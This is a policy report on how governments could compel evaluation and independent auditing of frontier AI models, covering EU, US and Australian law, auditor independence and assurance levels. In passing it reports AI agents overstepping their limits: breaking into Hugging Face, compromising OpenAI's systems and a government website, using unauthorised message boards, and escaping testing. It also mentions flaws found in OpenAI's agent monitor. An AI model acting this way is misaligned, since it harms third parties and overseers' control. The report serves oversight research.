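The summer's incidents have led to disagreement over whether the Act applies to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, several legal experts think it does not, while a Commission official argued that it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx points out that the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This somewhat supports the official's argument, though an accidental escape is not clearly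 a real-world test.

The Commission may have a better argument based on the duties of companies that already sell models with systemic risk. These companies must assess and reduce the risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it may learn of an unreleased model. But under the official's interpretation, the Act would apply to a model in testing only after an escape, which is too late for an evaluation meant to prevent one.

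Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their obligations, according to EUbusiness.

Foreign developers that do sell in the EU are covered, and they generally have to appoint a representative there, but the representative may have no copy of the model and little money. If the developer has no assets in the EU either, the Commission will have trouble collecting a fine, because courts elsewhere do not usually enforce another government's penalties. The Commission could still restrict sales. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not remove copies people had already downloaded, but the Commission could test those copies without the developer's help.

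A developer with large European assets can also pay the fine and still refuse access to the model. Articles 91 to 93 do not allow officials to search its offices or make their own copy of the weights, which may be on servers in another country. The Commission therefore still needs the company to hand over the model.

### Who would do the testing

The AI Office also has few people to evaluate models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, fewer than four for each of the roughly 10 developers that received safety questions. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the office working on AI safety. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

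Virkkunen has acknowledged that evaluating advanced models takes a lot of expertise and time. She told TVN24 that the Commission had sent companies guidance on external evaluations with its requests, which suggests that, for now, it expects to rely heavily on tests the companies arrange themselves. Hiring experts would help, but Christoph thinks the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller than the AI Office's own team. The Commission could therefore get employee-like access to a model but lack the skilled testers to make much use of it.

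Independent researchers have no right of access under these articles. A university team that suspects a dangerous flaw can send its evidence to the AI Office or apply to become an appointed expert, but it cannot demand to test the model. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms. The AI Act's experts must protect business secrets, so even a completed evaluation may give other researchers little to check.

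## Compulsory evaluation in the United States and Australia, and the legal limits on compulsion

No American AI law lets a regulator demand access to a model, as the European Commission can. California, New York and Illinois require developers to hand over documents, and Illinois will also require outside audits starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would give licensed assessors access to developers' systems, and the Australian government plans to make independent evaluation compulsory, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

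### What the state laws compel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, became the model for later laws. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also summarize for the state the risks from their internal use of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

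New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Amendments signed in March 2026 adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act still lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, which could matter later (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

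Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits check compliance, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Most it would compel | Who has the heaviest duties |
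|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Documents | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Documents | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual compliance audit | Large frontier developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Continuing assessment with access to systems | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
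| Australian AI Standards | Government plan, no draft law | Independent evaluation of models | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined |

Illinois gives developers a long time to prepare. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework also takes effect only in 2028, while disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start in 2027. The firm thinks the three laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers operate in these states as well as elsewhere.

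All three laws work reasonably well against refusal, since a missing document is easy to notice, but they are weaker against deception. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but California has no tests of its own to compare with what a developer publishes. One useful provision requires developers that redact trade secrets to keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena could still obtain it.

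### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a "large" developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it follows its own framework. To count as large, a developer must have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. "Very large" developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for internal use, and report at least every six months.

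An IVO would be entitled to "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs. The access clause does not mention weights or fine-tuning, so an IVO that wanted white-box access would have to argue that "systems" includes the model's internals. Elsewhere, the bill lists weights, training data and source code among the items that states could no longer force developers to show an auditor. If Congress wants white-box testing, naming these items in the access clause too would be safer.

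Developers could impose security rules on an IVO if the rules were narrowly tailored to protect confidential information. The IVO would have to report any material limit on its access, so the government would at least know about it. The annual auditor would get weaker terms, because the developer could ban note-taking and copying and insist that the review take place at the developer's offices.

The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment from an IVO at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier result, and could see the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials. The text is inconsistent about what officials would see from the annual audit. One clause gives them only a redacted report, while another requires developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

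A developer that refused to give an IVO access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is under 2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court. A court order is a more serious threat than the penalty, and it avoids the uncertainty over daily penalties in the EU's AI Act.

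After an assessment, a developer must tell the IVO within 14 days how it is responding to the recommendations, but the bill does not require it to carry them out. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), says outside evaluation needs mandatory correction of deficiencies, among other things, to be effective. Rubio-Licht also cites a Politico report that OpenAI supports the bill, and describes the bill as requiring developers to embed outside evaluators. However, the text requires "ongoing assessment", which an IVO could do without placing evaluators inside the company.

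In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful. The Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a developer's refusal to give access would not be enough by itself. As in the EU, a developer that blocks an evaluation may also be withholding the evidence needed to justify stronger action.

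The revenue thresholds leave a gap too. Suppose a company raises $30 billion, trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. With no revenue, the company would count as neither large nor very large, so the audit and assessment requirements would not apply to it, although the emergency powers would. SB 53 and RAISE have a similar gap. Setting the threshold to cover companies with either high spending or high revenue would close the gap.

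None of these measures gives a government tester access to the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal that would do so by making evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release. But under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would probably miss some deadlines on its present budget.

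### Pre-emption and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", this appears to cover existing laws, because the bill also stops states from enforcing such obligations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of its targets. The bill sets no later start date for pre-emption, but its own annual audits would begin at least a year after enactment. If Congress passed this version in 2027, Illinois's audits might never start, and federal audits would not replace them for at least a year.

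The restriction also has no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator criticised the bill's "three-year" pre-emption at a December panel. That limit comes from an earlier discussion draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and is not in H.R. 9925.

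On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text of the new version is not public. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

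The state laws stand for now. The Trump administration has tried to weaken such laws by other means, including an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. None of these measures is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC argues the administration cannot override state law without a statute. Political pressure may work better than legal challenges. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

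### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links the decision to a breach of a government health website by an OpenAI model. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, manage serious risks, maintain security controls and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

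Australia has no draft law yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the government still has to decide, including which companies are covered, what an evaluation involves and how large the "significant penalties" would be. "Independent evaluation" could mean anything from a questionnaire to full white-box testing, so it is too early to rank the plan against European legal powers.

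A parliamentary committee has since made more ambitious proposals. Its final report recommends independent evaluation and auditing, and envisages embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It also wants Australian agencies to get early access to frontier models trained in Australia. To encourage honest reporting, the committee would bar regulators from using companies' mandatory reports to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity to penalise those companies, though regulators could still investigate independently. These are recommendations to the government and do not change the law.

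Most frontier developers train their models outside Australia, and the committee suggests they could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related bodies in other countries. Developers would not have to repeat the same tests for every government, and Australia would benefit from larger testing teams. But Australia would depend on whatever access the foreign institute had. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so an American developer could withdraw and leave Australia with no evaluation to rely on. CAISI also does some testing in classified settings, so Australian officials might receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

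The Australian law could deal with this by accepting a foreign evaluation only if the evaluators had at least a set level of access and the Australian regulator received the full results. If no foreign institute could meet both conditions, the developer would have to admit Australian evaluators or stay out of the Australian market.

### Investigations without an AI law

American authorities can already demand a lot of information under general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer written questions, even if it has not accused them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships. When the FTC suspects unfair or deceptive practices, it can also issue civil investigative demands for documents, testimony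 and physical items.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation is evidence that the FTC can begin an inquiry without an AI statute, but it does not show that the agency can obtain a model or that any developer has given it one.

If a company ignores a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Courts usually agree if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant, a test the Supreme Court set out in United States v. Morton Salt (1950). The FTC also needs a connection to consumers or competition. The state laws help establish that connection, since a developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it may have deceived its customers. The FTC has much less to investigate if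 a company has no products and has made no promises.

Subpoenas and information orders mostly produce existing records and answers to questions. They can reveal that a developer's own staff found a dangerous capability, but they do not require anyone to run a new test. In civil lawsuits, however, the US federal rules for evidence-gathering let one side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information. Someone harmed by a model could therefore seek a court order to test it, but only after the harm has happened.

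Congress can also issue subpoenas, and the Democrats who take control in January have promised to do so. Lau and colleagues cite Senator Ed Markey's prediction that this will generate a huge amount of paperwork. But a committee can spend months in court enforcing a subpoena against a company that resists.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used emergency economic powers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial readiness, to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This suggests that a government can impose reporting quickly without new legislation, but that the next government can end it just as quickly.

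### Searches, trade secrets and compelled speech

A compulsory evaluation law would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge. The main precedents concern junkyards, hotels, pesticides and social media, so any account of how they apply to AI models is a prediction.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court let police inspect a car junkyard without a warrant because the industry was closely regulated. The Court set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest, surprise inspections must be necessary to serve that interest, and the law must both tell owners what to expect and limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

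In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court narrowed this exception. The city had required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the rule down because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. It also noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI is subject to far fewer rules than any of these, so a legislature should not count on courts adding it to the list.

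A statute could satisfy Patel by requiring a written demand and giving the developer a few days to object before a judge. The developer would have to preserve the model and its logs during that time. The FRONTIER Act could be vulnerable under Patel because it does not expressly pause its daily penalties while a developer challenges a demand in good faith. For surprise visits, inspectors could get an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of a crime if the inspection follows a neutral plan. Hiring private auditors does not avoid these requirements, because the Court has treated searches by private companies as government searches when regulations required them.

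Burger's limit on discretion would also affect the Trump administration's cyber-testing scheme if Congress made it compulsory. At present the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking outside validation. A developer facing compulsory inspection under secret criteria could argue that the law put no real limit on the inspectors' discretion.

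In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. The law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, so publishing them could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew in advance that the law allowed disclosure, so those that still applied for approval had no such claim.

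Drafters should state, before the developer submits anything, who will see it and what the government may publish. They should promise secrecy only where the government intends to keep it. A regulator that inspects weights on the developer's premises and publishes only test results is fairly safe legally, because the weights stay secret. Publishing the weights, or passing details of the architecture to a competitor, would be far riskier. Even then, the usual remedy is compensation, although this could run to billions of dollars for a frontier model.

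Developers could reply that being allowed to sell a product is not a government benefit for which they must give up property. The Court accepted a version of this argument in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), which concerned raisins, but distinguished Monsanto as a case about information on the hazards of a dangerous product. A law that required only information about serious dangers would therefore be easier to defend than one that required all of a developer's information.

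In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. It required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories, which the court said forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make a similar objection to the state frameworks' requirement that it publish its views on catastrophic risk.

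The government's best reply is that it can require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). A careful statute would require developers to report test scores, methods, dates and incidents rather than whether a model is "safe". It could also let them send the more sensitive material only to the regulator. Requiring developers to let inspectors run a model is even easier to defend because the developer does not have to say anything. Inspection may therefore raise fewer speech problems than a public report, even though it is more intrusive.

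### When the developer is abroad

A country can pass laws about foreign conduct that causes serious harm at home, but it cannot send inspectors into another country without that country's consent. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company selling API access to Americans. But unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, so officials might struggle even to deliver a demand.

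An American court also needs a sufficient connection between a company and the United States before it can order the company to do anything. Deliberately selling to Americans usually provides one, but just having a website that Americans can open usually does not. A court with jurisdiction can order a company to produce records held overseas even when foreign law forbids it. China's Data Security Law creates this conflict by requiring companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A company with a large American business might negotiate a compromise, but one with little to lose in the United States would probably follow Chinese law.

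Two Australian cases involving X show how much a company's local business matters to what a country can compel. In 2023 Australia's online safety regulator fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material, and a federal court later confirmed that X had to answer. In 2024 the same court refused to extend an order making X hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide, partly because the judge expected other countries to disregard it. A duty to allow evaluation as a condition of selling in Australia looks more like the first case, while an order to give access to a data centre in another country looks more like the second.

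If a developer has no assets, staff or customers in a country, the country has almost no way to compel an evaluation. It could impose a fine but could not collect it. It could also ask the developer's home government to obtain the evidence, but that government may refuse, especially if it regards the model as a national asset. If the developer later seeks local investors, hires staff or starts selling there, the country can make access to the model a condition of doing so. Until then, it can test anything the developer has published, and regulate companies within its borders that supply the developer or distribute its models.

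## Third-party audits when the developer does not choose the auditor

A government that can compel an evaluation must also decide who conducts it. Under the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act, developers hire their own auditors. The EU comes closest to the opposite arrangement, because the Commission can appoint the experts itself.

A developer can influence an audit without choosing the auditor. Someone has to pay for the work, decide which questions it covers, give the auditor access to the systems, approve the published text and decide when the work ends. Control over one of these can make up for losing another. If a regulator picks the auditor by lottery but the developer sets the questions, the audit may not cover the subject that worried the regulator.

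### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment, following its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 of free API credits.

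The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed period. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

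METR had wanted such investigations to trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it, but this one did not attempt to. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

OpenAI and the researchers planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

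To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity. This is a good check against careless omissions but a weaker one against deception, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Forging them would still have required making more than 70,000 messages and files agree with about 1,300 transcripts.

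They also depended on an OpenAI model for most of the analysis, because the transcripts were too long for three people. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. An auditor with its own computing budget could have repeated some of the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed that model to read the transcripts.

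OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the published version whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They stated that it had not, except where noted.

The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected its decisions on drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. The pressure arose because METR needed OpenAI's permission to do the next investigation. METR had taken no money from OpenAI, so paying it from another source would not have removed this pressure.

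### Who approves the published report

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two people who said that in the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information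 but did not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Developers fear that an evaluator who learns one company's trade secrets could take them to a rival. The fear is reasonable because METR and Apollo Research both work with several developers. But the details a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, are sometimes what explains why the model is dangerous. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so the company could use a legitimate secrecy clause to hide an embarrassing finding.

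METR's publication rights have varied a lot between projects. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of OpenAI's pre-release tests of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (METR, 2025). It also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says the four companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control.

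Deeper access has not always come with more freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. Staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, although OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose major ones. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The review probably made OpenAI safer but gave outsiders little they could check.

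A regulator could reduce disputes over redactions by receiving the unredacted report and deciding what counts as a trade secret. The developer could then remove only those secrets from the public version.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the organisations would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

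| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, who can speak about confidential matters only with staff OpenAI has authorised |
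| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal computations during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI chose all four evaluators. In many cases it also approves the individual researchers, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Goodfire's task looks more like contract research than an audit. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the main reasons for having an auditor inside the company.

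The assessors also have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's decision is unlikely to do so under those conditions. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

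Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

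By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said that OpenAI was not providing the promised access and had treated the entire scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

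The dispute is public partly because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the terms and limits of its work, which Apollo considered essential, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports. But Apollo can do little beyond complaining. In September, a coalition of evaluators that includes METR had asked for much stronger terms, including the same access to systems as an internal assessor, contact with the company's board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). No law requires OpenAI to accept any of them.

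Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Reuters reported that they were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

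The experimenters randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their auditors. In the other group, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent technical staff to repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the experimenters took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in the reformed group also reduced their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

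Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new rules. Their incentives therefore explain the improvement better than differences in skill or character. But the experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### Applying the result to AI

In Gujarat, auditors mostly wanted fees from the plants. AI evaluators also want access, and paying them from a central fund does not make an unwilling developer provide it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public, as having no company involvement. To reproduce the incentives of the Gujarat reform, a law would have to guarantee every assigned auditor access, even if the auditor's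 last report had angered the developer.

The fund would also have to cover computing. The Hugging Face team used about $67,000 of API credits a day. At that rate, a four-month assessment with 85 working days would cost about $5.7 million, excluding salaries. A regulator could instead require developers to supply the computing for free, as long as they could not ration it to slow down the audit.

A lottery works only if enough qualified auditors can take part. Suppose a country has six competent teams and excludes any that has worked with the developer in the past year. A developer that hired four of them for small projects would leave two for the lottery. If one of those was busy, the regulator would have no choice of auditor. A ban on being embedded at two developers at once, which the companies discussed with evaluators, would shrink the pool further.

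A regulator could avoid some of these problems by drawing individual experts instead of whole organisations, and by putting staff from a government institute on each team. It could also allow one member with recent experience of the developer, who would know where to look, as long as somebody else led the work. Such a team would probably find more than one with no recent experience of the developer, though it would be less independent formally.

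The random re-checks are the easiest part of the experiment to copy. The developer preserves the exact model version and logs, and a second team repeats a random sample of the tests. If an auditor had misreported 10% of 200 tests, repeating 20 of them would catch at least one false result about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). This discourages auditors from misreporting, but it doesn't catch a developer that shows the same doctored model to both teams.

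Gujarat's auditors compared measurements with a legal limit, but AI auditors often have to invent the measurement, and the developer may know best how to elicit its model's full capabilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cyber test in which a tenfold increase in the token budget improved a model's performance by up to 59%. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and, where they need it, access to the model's reasoning. An auditor who refused all this help to stay independent could badly underestimate a model. A better rule would let the developer give advice, let the auditor decide whether to follow it, and require that the advice be published afterwards.

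Honest reports must also reach someone who can act on them. Gujarat's regulator could order a polluting plant to close, so plants had a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. A randomly assigned auditor would have less effect on an AI developer that faced no penalty for an unfavorable report. A developer with no business in the regulator's country could ignore the assignment.

### Four levels of assurance

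Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The levels rate the confidence an audit can support, whereas the access levels in Charnock and colleagues' scheme describe what testers receive.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. For example, they may test an unreleased model and read the developer's test results, but accept the developer's word that this is the model it plans to release.

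At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. They might compare a safety policy with records of the decisions made under it and interview the staff who made them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

AAL-3 requires auditors to take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

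To reach AAL-4, auditors would need evidence that the developer could not easily forge. They would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, that the logs were complete, and that the developer's list included every important model and training run. Compute allocation records, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, could help with the last check, because a large hidden training run would leave some compute unaccounted for.

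The Hugging Face investigation falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The researchers obtained more than a thousand private transcripts and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they left most of the reading to an AI model, studied only one incident and relied on OpenAI to produce the data. OpenAI's November assessments also examine some areas in depth but do not cover the whole organisation.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from greater demand for audits but would also have to follow the proposed rules.

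### Testing weights without holding them

Developers often refuse white-box access because they fear losing the weights. Confidential computing could reduce that risk. It uses processors that keep a program and its data encrypted in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

An audit could work as follows.

1. The auditor writes a test program, and the developer encrypts the weights.
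2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed certificate containing the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The developer and the auditor check the certificate. The developer then releases the key to the weights, and the auditor releases the key to any secret test questions.
4. The program runs the model and examines its activations or gradients inside the enclave.
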